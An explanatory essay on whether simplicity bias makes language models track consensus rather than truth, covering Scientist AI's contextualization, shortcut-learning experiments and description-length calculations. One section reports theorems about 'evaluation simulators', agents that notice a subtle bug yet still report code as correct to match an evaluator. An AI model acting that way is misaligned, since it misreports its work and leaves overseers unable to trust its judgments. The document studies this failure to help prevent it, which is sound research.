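# Does simplicity bias make a learned world model confuse what people say with what is true?

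## What does it mean for a model to confuse assertion with truth?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text written by people. Much of what people write is true, which is why such a model can answer so many questions correctly. But people also repeat false claims. Many have written that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye. The wall is a few metres wide and the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so nobody could see it from there.

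A model trained on enough travel writing will predict the sentence "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" very well. It may represent internally that the claim is false and that travel writers like it anyway, or it may have learned only which words tend to follow which, without representing anything about the wall. Its predictions can be identical in both cases. The difference matters when someone asks whether the wall really is visible from the Moon and the model repeats what travel writers say instead of giving the true answer.

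Here, an *assertion* is the event of a source saying or writing a claim, whether or not the claim is true. *Truth-assertion collapse* is the failure in which someone asks a model whether a claim is true and the model answers with what people would say about it.

### Predicting text and inferring facts

During training, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The *prediction loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the continuation that actually came, so the loss is near zero when that probability was high and large when it was low. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The loss depends only on the text, so the wall can affect it only through what people wrote.

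Predicting text well still seems to require some grasp of what the text is about. A network's *world model* is whatever it has learned about how parts of the world depend on one another, in a form that helps it predict. Some quantities in a world model are *latent variables*, which means they never appear directly in the data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the planet Neptune as an example. Astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it stayed latent for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846.

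A model that has only text to go on can't observe whether a claim is true, so it has to infer this from what people write. A *truth variable* is a latent variable that represents whether a claim is true and helps explain who asserts it. A *consensus variable* represents what sources tend to agree on, which may not be true.

Evidence bears on a latent variable through its *posterior probability*, the probability that remains after one takes the data into account. Write T = 1 if the claim is true and A = 1 if a given source asserts it. Bayes' rule gives

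P(T = 1 | A = 1) = P(A = 1 | T = 1) P(T = 1) / P(A = 1).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a reader initially gives the claim a 0.5 probability of being true. A travel writer would repeat it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false, because it sounds good. Reading it in the travel writer's article raises the reader's probability only to 0.6. An astronaut who had stood on the Moon might assert it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.01 if it were false, so hearing it from the astronaut would raise the reader's probability to about 0.99. How strongly an assertion supports a claim depends on how much more likely the speaker is to make it if the claim is true than if it is false.

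### Two explanations of one sentence

A model can account for an assertion in two ways. Drawn as causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing helps to determine another, they look like this:

```
ASSERTION-ONLY DIAGRAM

  topic ------------------+
                          +--> assertion
  speaker ----------------+


TRUTH DIAGRAM

  fact -------------------+
  speaker's knowledge ----+--> assertion
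  speaker's motives ------+
```

The assertion-only diagram amounts to a table of who says what about which topic. It can be a very good table, with a consensus variable that summarises many of its entries, but it has no place for whether the claim is so. The truth diagram has such a place. It predicts an assertion by considering both possibilities for the fact and weighting each by its probability:

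P(A = 1) = P(T = 1) P(A = 1 | T = 1) + P(T = 0) P(A = 1 | T = 0),

where the terms for the assertion depend on what the speaker knows and wants.

Now suppose that 80 out of every 100 travel articles on the wall repeat the claim. Here are three models that fit this fact.

| Model | P(claim is true) | P(asserted, if true) | P(asserted, if false) | Predicted rate of assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
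| No truth variable | none | none | none | 0.80 |
| Truth variable, claim probably false | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Truth variable, claim probably true | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

The model that rejects the claim, the model that accepts it and the model with no view on it all have the same average loss, about 0.72 bits per article, and no model can do better without knowing more about the individual articles. So a model can predict one kind of repetition as well as possible whatever value its truth variable takes, or even if it has no such variable.

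More data helps if it includes speakers whose words depend on the fact in some other way. If the text contains astronauts who deny seeing the wall, the model that accepts the claim will have a higher loss unless it includes some other reason for their denials. The model without a truth variable can fit the denials more easily, by adding an entry to its table for what astronauts say, separate from the one for travel writers. With enough entries, the assertion-only diagram can match any pattern in the training text, so it differs from the truth diagram in how it handles questions that the entries don't settle.

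People are wrong about some of these questions. Both diagrams predict that travel writers will keep repeating the claim, but only the truth diagram allows a model to predict this and still give the claim a low probability. People are silent on other questions. Hardly anyone has written about whether a particular motorway is visible from the Moon. A model with variables for width and distance can apply what it has learned from other objects, whereas a model of assertions can only predict what people would say if the subject came up. People also lie about some questions. Suppose a manufacturer would deny a defect with probability 0.95 if there were none and 0.90 if there were one. If the product had an even chance of being sound before the denial, the denial should raise that probability only to about 0.51. The assertion-only diagram predicts the denial just as accurately, but contains no information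 about the defect except the denial.

A truth variable allows the model's estimate of a fact to differ from its prediction of what people will say. That estimate can still be wrong, as the bottom row of the table shows.

### Collapse in the representation and collapse in the answer

Truth-assertion collapse can come about in two places, and the remedies differ.

In *collapse in the representation*, the model never learns a truth variable distinct from consensus. For example, a network that has learned about the Great Wall only from travel writing might have a variable for what such writing agrees on, but none for what is true. Suppose it is then told that the human eye resolves details about one arcminute across, which is more than 100 kilometres at the distance of the Moon. For a model with a truth variable, this is nearly decisive evidence that the wall can't be seen from the Moon. In the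 collapsed network, the measurement can't change the answer unless people who mention arcminutes also tend to say something different about the wall. Asking the question differently won't help, because the network has no separate estimate of the truth to elicit.

In *collapse in the answer*, the model has a truth variable but does not base its answers on it. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, two policies fit the training data equally well: report whether the code is correct, or report what the engineer would say. The two policies give different answers when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that has detected such a bug and still outputs "correct" an *evaluation simulator*.

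They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the mistakes follow a pattern the agent can learn, then every agent that performs optimally under the training objective is an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator, provided that the training method is indifferent between equally capable agents. A tendency to learn simpler functions violates that condition, and could make honesty more or less likely depending on which policy is simpler.

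The theorems concern collapse in the answer only. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model of the world contains the same variables as the world itself, so an agent without a truth variable cannot arise in their setting. This restriction matters because they define an answer as honest if it gives the value that the agent's own model makes most probable. If the variable a model uses to answer questions about truth actually tracks consensus, the model can meet this standard perfectly and still repeat every popular error. Training for honesty therefore addresses collapse in the answer, but collapse in the representation requires an earlier change to the data or the objective that favors forming the missing variable.

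### Scientist AI and the rewriting of text

The distinction matters most for Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, the non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present it as a non-agentic predictor, a system that estimates probabilities without choosing its outputs to bring about any outcome. It is still under development. In September 2026 LawZero announced 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments for the next phase, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

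The pipeline has three stages. The first rewrites raw text into a dataset D of statements that are all true. In the second, a network learns to estimate the posterior P(y | x, D), the probability that a statement y is true given a context x and all the data. In the third, ordinary program code controls what is released. It can use the predictor to estimate the risk that an answer, or an action that another AI system proposes, would cause a particular harm, and block it if the risk is too high. The value of this check depends on the predictor estimating whether the harm would occur. If it predicted what people would say about the harm instead, it would pass on their misconceptions and any popular lies.

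The rewriting stage, *contextualization*, is where the design tries to keep assertion and truth apart. Suppose the raw text is a line from a travel guide: "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon." The rewriting procedure has to decide what kind of record this is. Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed computations and proven statements count as factual observations. The line is none of these, so it becomes a *communication act*, with its source and date attached:

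> A travel guide stated in 2009: "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon."

This record is true even though the guide was wrong. The claim itself also gets a form of its own, in what Bengio and colleagues call factual syntax:

> The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.

When the sentence is written this way and no observation backs it, it stands for a latent variable whose probability the predictor has to estimate. Users can ask about the wall in the factual form and about travel guides in the other form.

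Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, illustrate the intended benefit of contextualization by imagining an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A model that learns from the raw text comes to claim that the Earth is flat, and each further copy makes the problem harder to repair. After contextualization, the model learns more from each copy about the people who make the claim, and its estimate of the Earth's shape need not change. Bengio said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that runs a podcast, that a group of people with shared false beliefs may explain the copies better than a flat Earth does, given everything else in the data about the planet. He also said that one can only ever ask an ordinary language model how a person would respond. This is a strong claim, because it implies that truth-assertion collapse,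 in one form or the other, is normal in existing systems.

The rewriting alone would not make a network learn a truth variable. A predictor could treat every communication act as just a fact about travel guides, without representing whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a training requirement that whenever a record reports that somebody asserted a claim, the latent variables used to explain the record must include the truth of that claim. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same programme, Bengio mentions the speaker's intentions as another candidate cause. With the rewriting and the training requirement, people specify the truth diagram by hand and the network has to fill it in.

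How well contextualization works is unknown. Bengio and colleagues specify its requirements but give no completed algorithm, so a way to sort proven claims from merely asserted ones at the scale of the internet is still to be built. A deeper difficulty is that labelling a variable doesn't fix what it tracks. A designer can force a network to have a variable labelled "the wall is visible from the Moon", but the network could set it high whenever many sources agree. The variable would then track consensus, and the representation would again have collapsed truth into assertion. Bengio and colleagues write of preventing this "collapse of factual syntax into communication-act semantics". They argue that it won't happen because facts explain assertions across many sources more economically than the assertions explain themselves, an assumption they say needs empirical testing. When an audience member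 at the talk asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio answered that the meaning of the latent variables might drift, and that he could not completely rule this out.

Neural networks tend to rely on the simpler functions among those that fit their data, a tendency known as *simplicity bias*. If a model of assertions alone is simpler to learn than one that also represents the facts behind them, and predicts the text as well, then a network with this bias should learn the model of assertions alone.

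## What is the evidence that networks prefer the simplest feature?

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network can compute and use to make predictions, such as the colour of an animal in a photograph. Usually several features predict the right answer, so we can't tell from a network's score which of them it uses. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A network that uses only colour will get nearly every picture right, but it will mistake polar bears for swans. Colour here is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts well in training but fails when conditions change.

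Researchers test which feature a network will use by training it on data in which they control how well each feature predicts the answer and how complicated each feature is. These properties are hard to control in real text, so most of the evidence comes from images and artificial data.

### Simple features crowd out complex ones

Shah and colleagues built examples with 50 features, each of which determined the label perfectly on its own. One feature has a simple rule, in which values above zero belong to one class and values below zero to the other. For each of the other 49, the two classes alternate in five bands along the number line, so the rule needs four dividing points. They call a feature simpler if the boundary it needs between the classes has fewer straight pieces.

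They then applied a randomization test to the trained networks, replacing each test example's value for one feature with the value from another example picked at random. This breaks the link between the feature and the label and leaves everything else as it was. Accuracy falls to 50%, the level of guessing, if the network relies on that feature alone, and stays the same if the network ignores it.

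When Shah and colleagues randomized the simple feature, the networks did no better than chance. Randomizing all 49 complex features at once changed none of the networks' answers and hardly altered their confidence. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and when there were 249 complex features instead of 49. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks learned to use the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples, so the complex features weren't too hard to learn.

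The same thing happened with images that had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

Networks can rely on a simple feature even when complex features predict the labels better. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature until it predicted only 95% of the labels, while the complex features, now with seven bands each, still predicted all of them. Six fully connected networks of different sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, at least five points below what the complex features would have allowed. Their accuracy fell to about 50% when the simple feature was random. On the training examples they scored between 98.4% and 99.9%, more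 than the noisy feature allows, so they had presumably memorised many of the exceptions.

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) provides some theory behind these results. It considers data in which one feature separates the classes with a single dividing point and any number of others separate them in more complicated ways. The paper proves, under some technical conditions, that if training converges, a very wide network with one hidden layer ends up depending on the simple feature alone. The proof doesn't cover deeper networks. In experiments on photographs, including pictures of water birds and land birds, trained networks used only a small part of the useful information in each image.

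### Which cues do networks choose?

Shah and colleagues decided in advance which features were simple. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, made several features equally predictive of the label to find the order in which networks prefer them. Their images showed plain objects that differed in colour, shape, size and orientation. During training these cues always varied together, so every object of one colour also had the same shape, size and orientation, and a network could get every label right from any one cue. The test images combined cues from different classes. If an image had the colour of class 3, the shape of class 2 and the size of class 1, the network's answer showed which cue it had learned to use.

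All three kinds of network, including a vision transformer, classified by colour almost every time. Two of them were only 33% accurate on the other cues, no better than guessing among three classes. The third, a ResNet, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. Ten runs from different random starting points gave much the same ranking.

Scimeca and colleagues then looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn each cue, fitting the training labels with under 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 weren't enough for orientation. The networks' preferences followed this order exactly.

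The results for photographs of faces were less clear. The networks used ethnicity more than gender and gender more than age, but no cue dominated, and the three cues together could not explain the networks' perfect score on the training pattern. The networks had probably found another feature that nobody had labelled. Such tests on natural data are generally limited in this way, because the experimenter can only test for features that somebody has thought of.

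### When an easy feature beats an accurate one

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two properties that earlier experiments had often mixed. A feature's *predictivity* is how well it predicts the label, and its *availability* is how easily the network can extract and use it. Their artificial data had a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that predicted it no better. They made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution to the input.

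A network can reasonably make some use of a shortcut that carries information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data, and counted only reliance on the shortcut beyond the optimum as bias. The networks relied too much on the more available feature when both features were 90% predictive, and even when the shortcut was only 85% predictive, if the amplification was strong enough. Deeper networks were more biased, and networks without nonlinear units showed little bias.

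For a simple nonlinear network, Hermann and colleagues derive how the two properties trade off. Let *a* be the amplification of a feature and *μ* a measure of its strength that rises with its predictivity. Under their approximations, the network relies more on feature 1 than on feature 2 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂.

A feature with 90% predictivity has μ ≈ 1.28, and one with 85% has μ ≈ 1.04. According to the formula, the network would favor the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification was about 1.24 times the other's. Linear networks have no such bias in this analysis.

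Similar effects appeared in images. When the colours of a circle and a square both predicted the label, a ResNet relied more on the colour of the larger object, even when that colour was less reliable. In photographs of birds, the network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour reduced this excess reliance.

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the number of pieces in its decision boundary, and amplifying a feature does not change that number. So this experiment suggests that networks prefer features that are easy to learn, which may not always be the simplest ones.

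### Four meanings of "simple"

In one sense, a function is simple if it has a short description. The standard measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces the function's outputs. No procedure can compute this in general, so researchers use substitutes, such as the number of parameters a network needs to compute the function, or the Lempel–Ziv complexity of the list of outputs, which is low if the list is repetitive and so compresses well.

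It can also be simple in the sense that it takes up a large share of parameter space, so that many settings of a network's parameters produce it. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, filled a small network with random parameters and looked at which function came out. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. If all were equally likely, two random networks would practically never compute the same one. In fact some functions had a high probability, and all of these had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. The probability P(f) of a function f with estimated complexity K(f) roughly obeys

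P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants that do not depend on f. Each extra bit of complexity lowers the ceiling on the probability by the same factor.

Mingard and colleagues (2019) argue in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that a simple function is more probable than a complex one because a complex function generally imposes more conditions on the parameters, so fewer settings satisfy them all. The strength of this effect varies between networks. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) drew 100 million random parameter settings for ten-layer networks. When they drew the parameters from a wide enough range, each simple function was still more probable than each complex one, but there were so many more complex functions that a random network usually computed one of those.

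These measurements describe networks before training. Scimeca and colleagues connected them to training by disturbing the parameters of trained networks and then retraining the networks. Networks that used colour returned to their original cue after larger disturbances than networks that used other cues did, which suggests that solutions based on colour fill more of the parameter space. This measure didn't perfectly match the networks' preferences, because it put shape ahead of size, the reverse of their order in the earlier ranking.

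Third, a function can be simple because it is easy to learn, meaning that *gradient descent*, the usual training algorithm, needs few examples or training steps to find it. Finally, a function can be simple because it takes little computation to evaluate. The experiments here hardly test this last meaning. The closest is a variant by Hermann and colleagues in which a feature passes through extra random layers before it reaches the network, so the network must do more work to recover it.

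| Meaning of "simple" | How the experiments measure it |
|---|---|
| Short description | Lempel–Ziv complexity (Valle-Pérez and colleagues); smallest network that fits the labels (Scimeca and colleagues); pieces in the boundary (Shah and colleagues) |
| Large share of parameter space | Random parameters (Valle-Pérez and colleagues); disturbance and retraining (Scimeca and colleagues) |
| Ease of learning by gradient descent | Amplification (Hermann and colleagues) |
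| Little computation | No direct measure; extra layers come closest (Hermann and colleagues) |

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, reviews the rival definitions and expects most of them to agree except for carefully constructed functions. His own experiments use such a function, which labels a string of 20 bits by whether ten secretly chosen positions contain an odd or even number of ones. There are 184,756 ways to choose the positions, so naming the right ones takes fewer than 18 bits, and evaluating the rule means counting to ten at most. Yet these functions, called *parities*, are known to be hard for gradient descent to learn, because knowing some of the positions gives no hint about the others. The opposite case is a long table of unrelated facts, which has a long description even though looking up an entry takes almost no work.

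Which meaning of "simple" applies affects the choice between the assertion-only diagram and the truth diagram, because a truth variable might shorten the total description of a large body of text and still be hard for gradient descent to find.

### When a costlier feature pays for itself

If networks always took the simplest feature, they would never learn anything complicated. A *two-part code* gives a more precise account of the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. Imagine that a sender has to transmit the labels of a dataset to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender first transmits a model M and then whatever is needed to correct its predictions. The total number of bits is

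L(M) + L(D|M),

where L(M) is the length of the model's description and L(D|M) is the length of the data D given the model. The second term is the model's total prediction loss on the labels, measured in bits. The best model has the lowest total.

The cost of the model is paid once, while the cost of its errors grows with every example. Suppose that model 1 is cheap and costs h₁ bits per example, and that model 2 is longer but costs only h₂. Model 2 becomes the better choice when the number of examples exceeds

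N* = (L(M₂) − L(M₁)) / (h₁ − h₂).

For example, suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and is right 75% of the time, so that encoding each label takes about 0.81 more bits. Suppose a shape rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and is always right. With 500 examples, the total is about 506 bits for the colour rule and 1,000 for the shape rule. With 5,000 examples, the colour rule's total rises to about 4,156 bits, while the shape rule's stays at 1,000. The shape rule starts to give the smaller total at about 1,110 examples. If both rules were equally accurate, h₁ − h₂ would be zero, and the longer rule would have the larger total however many examples there were. This was the situation in the experiments with several perfect features.

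*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks switch features where the two-part code predicts they will. The networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one experiment, the digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour did in only 75% of the images. Networks with little training data used the colour as a shortcut, but with more data they switched to the shape.

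In another experiment, Marty and colleagues made shape the simpler feature. They flipped 15% of the labels, so shape was right only 85% of the time. They also reversed the meaning of the colours in half of the images, which made colour useless by itself, and added a column of pixels at the edge that showed which meaning applied. The column could contain any of 100 random patterns. A network that memorised all of them could combine the pattern with the colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones, but this method would fail on a new pattern. The networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but switched to the patterns when they had more. So more data can also make a network replace a reliable feature with a complicated one that predicts better only under the training conditions.

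Marty and colleagues repeated the comparison with different amounts of noise and numbers of patterns. The dataset sizes at which the networks switched features correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts an abrupt switch at a single point.

The result is only indirect evidence that networks prefer short descriptions, because Marty and colleagues could not measure L(M) directly. Instead, they trained fresh networks on growing samples in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra loss before the predictions settled. A feature that networks learn from a few examples therefore counts as having a short description. In effect, they showed that the speed at which networks learn each feature by itself predicts which one they will use when both are present. The method requires training many networks from scratch,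 so they tested it only on small networks and simple images.

The two-part code may also explain why the networks of Shah and colleagues stuck to a feature that was only 95% accurate. That feature gave no information on 10% of the examples, so encoding the labels with it takes about 0.1 bits per label, compared with a full bit when guessing. Switching to a complex but perfect feature would therefore save only about 0.1 bits per label, a tenth of what it would save if the noisy feature weren't available. It would take roughly ten times as many examples for that saving to outweigh the bits needed to describe the complex feature. Shah and colleagues had only made sure that there were enough examples to learn the complex features on their own.

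By this logic, because language models train on so much text, which of two explanations is shorter should matter only if they predict almost equally well. The three models of the Great Wall articles meet this condition, since they had exactly the same loss.

### Evidence from transformers and language models

*Transformers*, the type of network behind large language models, also show the bias. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, trained transformers on artificial functions with noisy inputs and tested whether they had learned the correct noise-free function. The transformers succeeded on some simple functions where an older architecture failed. They typically failed on random functions, especially when the best predictor for the noisy data was less sensitive to input changes than the true function, in which case they learned that predictor instead.

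Paren compared small transformers with plain fully connected networks on noisy parities. The transformers handled noise better but had trouble learning complex features, even when those features were very predictive and data was plentiful. The plain networks showed the opposite pattern. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

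His experiments also qualify the prediction that networks learn harder features when given more data. With a fixed number of training steps, transformers were sometimes less accurate when they had more distinct examples. Their accuracy on the training data was also low, so they had not learned the feature in time. When Paren increased the number of steps along with the data, the effect weakened but remained. Marty and colleagues avoided this problem by training each network until it stopped improving.

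Experiments on real text show the same general pattern, though they are less controlled. Early in training, a language model's predictions mostly reflect how common each word is, and it soon learns which word tends to follow which. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reviews these findings and warns that the bias may be towards frequent patterns in the data, which are often simple too. A model could pick up a popular myth because it is easy to represent or because it appears so often, and it would be hard to tell which.

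Shortcuts exist in text. In one standard task, a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The task makes no sense without the first sentence, and guessing is right 33.3% of the time. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small language model trained on the second sentence alone reached 61.6% accuracy, compared with 89.4% when trained on both. The wording of the second sentence is evidently enough to predict many of the answers. This result does not show whether a network given both sentences uses the shortcut, and finding out would require a randomization test.

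*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) comes closer to showing actual reliance. It finds that language models associate certain sentence structures with certain subject areas, and do worse when a familiar structure appears in an unfamiliar area. The paper treats its results on GPT-4o and Llama-4 as speculative, because outsiders can't check whether their training data contained the correlation. It does not test models that reason step by step before answering.

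*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) provides the example closest to truth-assertion collapse. It studies correlations such as the one between people's names and nationalities. The stronger the correlation in training, the more confidently the models gave false answers that agreed with it. Methods based on signs of uncertainty or on the model's internal state failed to catch these errors. Training the models to decline questions they could not answer did not help either.

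### Can training remove the bias?

Some obvious remedies for this preference fail. Shah and colleagues trained several networks independently and averaged their answers, but each network had learned the same simple feature, so the average ignored the complex ones too. *Adversarial training*, which trains a network on inputs altered slightly to fool it, made the networks somewhat harder to fool, but they still didn't use any complex feature.

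Changes to the network or its objective have had more effect. Paren cites work by Teney and colleagues, who designed networks with unusual activation functions (the nonlinear operation inside each unit) that favour complex functions over simple ones. Peters and colleagues deliberately got transformers stuck in a wrong solution, then got them out by adding a term to the loss that penalised solutions highly sensitive to their input, so this method did not work simply by favouring complexity.

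Another approach is to change the data. The two-part code implies that a network will stop relying on a shortcut sooner if the shortcut makes more errors, and adding examples from more varied conditions can increase those errors. Marty and colleagues suggest that prior training on diverse data also helps, because the network then starts with part of the complex feature already learned. For language models, *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proposes finding the examples whose loss falls early, which it attributes to an easy feature, and repeating or rephrasing the others so that the harder features get more weight. But an example can also be hard to predict because it is wrong or random, and repeating it would then teach the model nothing useful.

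A different approach is to let the network learn the simple feature and then look for another solution. Morwani and colleagues train one network, find the directions in the input that it depends on, and remove them from the data. They then train a second network on what is left, so it has to use something else. The combined models were significantly more robust to random noise in the images. Other methods train several networks at once and penalise them for being sensitive to the same changes in the input.

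These methods produce alternatives, but if they all fit the original training data equally well, we can't use that data to choose among them. We need examples on which the alternatives disagree, or we need to know in advance which feature is right. To separate truth from consensus this way, we would need claims that many people make and that somebody has independently checked, including enough false ones.

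## Which is cheaper to learn, "people say X" or "X is true and people report it"?

Representing a fact may save more bits than it uses, because one fact can help to predict what many people say. A model that represents the facts as well as what people say can therefore have a shorter total description than one that records only what people say, even though it has more parts. The two-part code lets us calculate when this happens.

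### Ten sources and a thousand claims

Suppose ten sources each judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no claims, half of which are true. Each source is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A sender has to transmit all 10,000 answers to a receiver who knows the claims but none of the answers.

First we need a price for each parameter of the model. A standard charge is half the base-2 logarithm of the number of cases, which for 1,000 claims is

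½ log₂ 1,000 ≈ 4.983 bits.

A thousand cases determine a percentage only to within about a point, so sending it more precisely is useless. *Asymptotic Model Selection for Directed Networks with Hidden Variables* (Geiger, Heckerman and Meek, 2013) derives this penalty and extends it to models with hidden variables.

The simplest model codes each source separately. Every source says yes to about half of the claims, so each answer costs one full bit. With one parameter per source, the total is

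10 × 1,000 + 10 × 4.983 ≈ 10,050 bits.

This is longer than necessary, because the sources agree more often than they would by chance. Two of them give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

A second model captures all such patterns with a table that gives the probability of every possible combination of ten answers. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and their probabilities must add up to one, so the table has 1,023 parameters. It brings the cost of the data down to 8,154 bits, but the table itself is expensive:

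8,154 + 1,023 × 4.983 ≈ 8,154 + 5,098 = 13,252 bits.

With more than about 3,200 claims, the table would become cheaper than coding each source separately.

The third model has one hidden bit for each claim, and each source reports this bit with some reliability. If the receiver knew the bit, each answer would cost only

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.722 bits,

or 7.219 bits for all ten. Sending the bit as well would bring this to 8.219 bits per claim. The sender can do slightly better by not sending the bit and coding the ten answers by their average probability over its two values. This avoids paying for whatever the answers leave uncertain about the bit, which is 0.065 bits on average. The data then cost 8.154 bits per claim, the same as with the full table. But the model needs only eleven parameters, ten for the reliabilities and one for how often the bit is 1, so the total is

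8,154 + 11 × 4.983 ≈ 8,209 bits.

Coding with the hidden bit takes about 1,840 fewer bits than separate coding and about 5,040 fewer than the table. A more flexible version lets each source have different error rates for the two values of the hidden bit. Geiger and colleagues show that such a model has at most 2n + 1 independent parameters for n sources. With the 10 sources here, the limit is 21 parameters, and the added flexibility takes only about 50 more bits.

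The number of bits counted for each parameter is approximate. According to *Asymptotic Model Selection for Naive Bayesian Networks* (2013), for models with a hidden bit it changes in special cases, such as when almost none of the answers depend on that bit. Such corrections are much too small to close the gaps between the three totals. The count is harder to apply to a neural network because, according to *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), the length of a network's description depends on how precisely one chooses to write down its parameters. So the example shows which statistical model has the shortest description, but not how many bits a hidden bit would add to the description of a network.

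### Fewer sources

With only one source, coding its answers directly takes 1,000 bits plus one parameter, or about 1,005 bits. Adding a hidden bit doesn't make the code shorter. As with the Great Wall articles, only the overall probability of a yes affects the predictions, and many combinations of the bit's probability and the source's reliability give the same overall probability. Geiger and colleagues use this case to show that the best-fitting settings can form a ridge instead of a single peak, so the model effectively has only one parameter.

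The saving grows with the number of independent sources:

| Independent sources | Coded separately | Full table | Shared hidden bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,005 | 1,005 | 1,005 |
| 2 | 2,010 | 1,919 | 1,919 |
| 3 | 3,015 | 2,795 | 2,780 |
| 10 | 10,050 | 13,252 | 8,209 |

Recording how often two sources agree is as simple as explaining their agreement by a hidden bit. The hidden bit is the simplest option only with three or more sources.

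### What does the hidden bit stand for?

The calculation used only the correlations among the sources' answers. It did not use the example's starting assumption that the sources are right 80% of the time, which is why it seems natural to call the hidden bit "the truth".

A model can save the same number of bits by counting votes. Suppose the sender transmits the ten answers to a claim in turn. The first takes 1 bit. The second takes 0.904 bits, because it probably matches the first, and the third takes 0.855. The number of bits per answer keeps falling towards 0.722. To predict the next answer, the receiver only has to subtract the number of noes so far from the number of yeses. If the difference is d, the odds that the hidden bit is 1 are 4ᵈ to 1. After six yeses and three noes, for example, the odds are 64 to 1, and the next source will say yes with probability 0.79. Over all ten answers,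 this rule uses exactly 8,154 bits for 1,000 claims. If some sources were more reliable than others, the rule would have to weight their votes differently, but it would still refer only to votes.

The data don't show which value of the bit means "true", because swapping 0 and 1 while changing each reliability from 80% to 20% gives the same predictions. To interpret the bit as truth, we have to assume that the sources are right more often than wrong.

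Researchers have used models of this kind for both purposes. Truth discovery methods, which *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) reviews, estimate how reliable each source is in order to find the true value when sources conflict. Anthropologists have used much the same mathematics to find out what a group believes. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) assumes a hidden answer key and gives each informant a competence D, the probability of knowing an answer. An informant who doesn't know guesses, so the probability of being right on a yes-or-no question is D + (1 − D)/2. A source that is right 80% of the time therefore has D = 0.6. The method estimates competence from how often informants agree with one another and gives more weight to the competent ones. In familiar areas of knowledge, it worked well with as few as four informants.

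The answer key in Romney and colleagues' method contains the culture's answers, although they call the assumption that a single key exists "common truth". *The relevance of traditional knowledge systems for ethnopharmacological research*, which recommends the method for studying folk medicine, defines the correct answer as the one most people give. If people agreed that a plant cures fever when it does nothing, the method would recover their answer just as well. The method also works when there is no answer beyond the consensus. For example, *The Interval Consensus Model* extends it to questions such as what probability people mean by "seldom".

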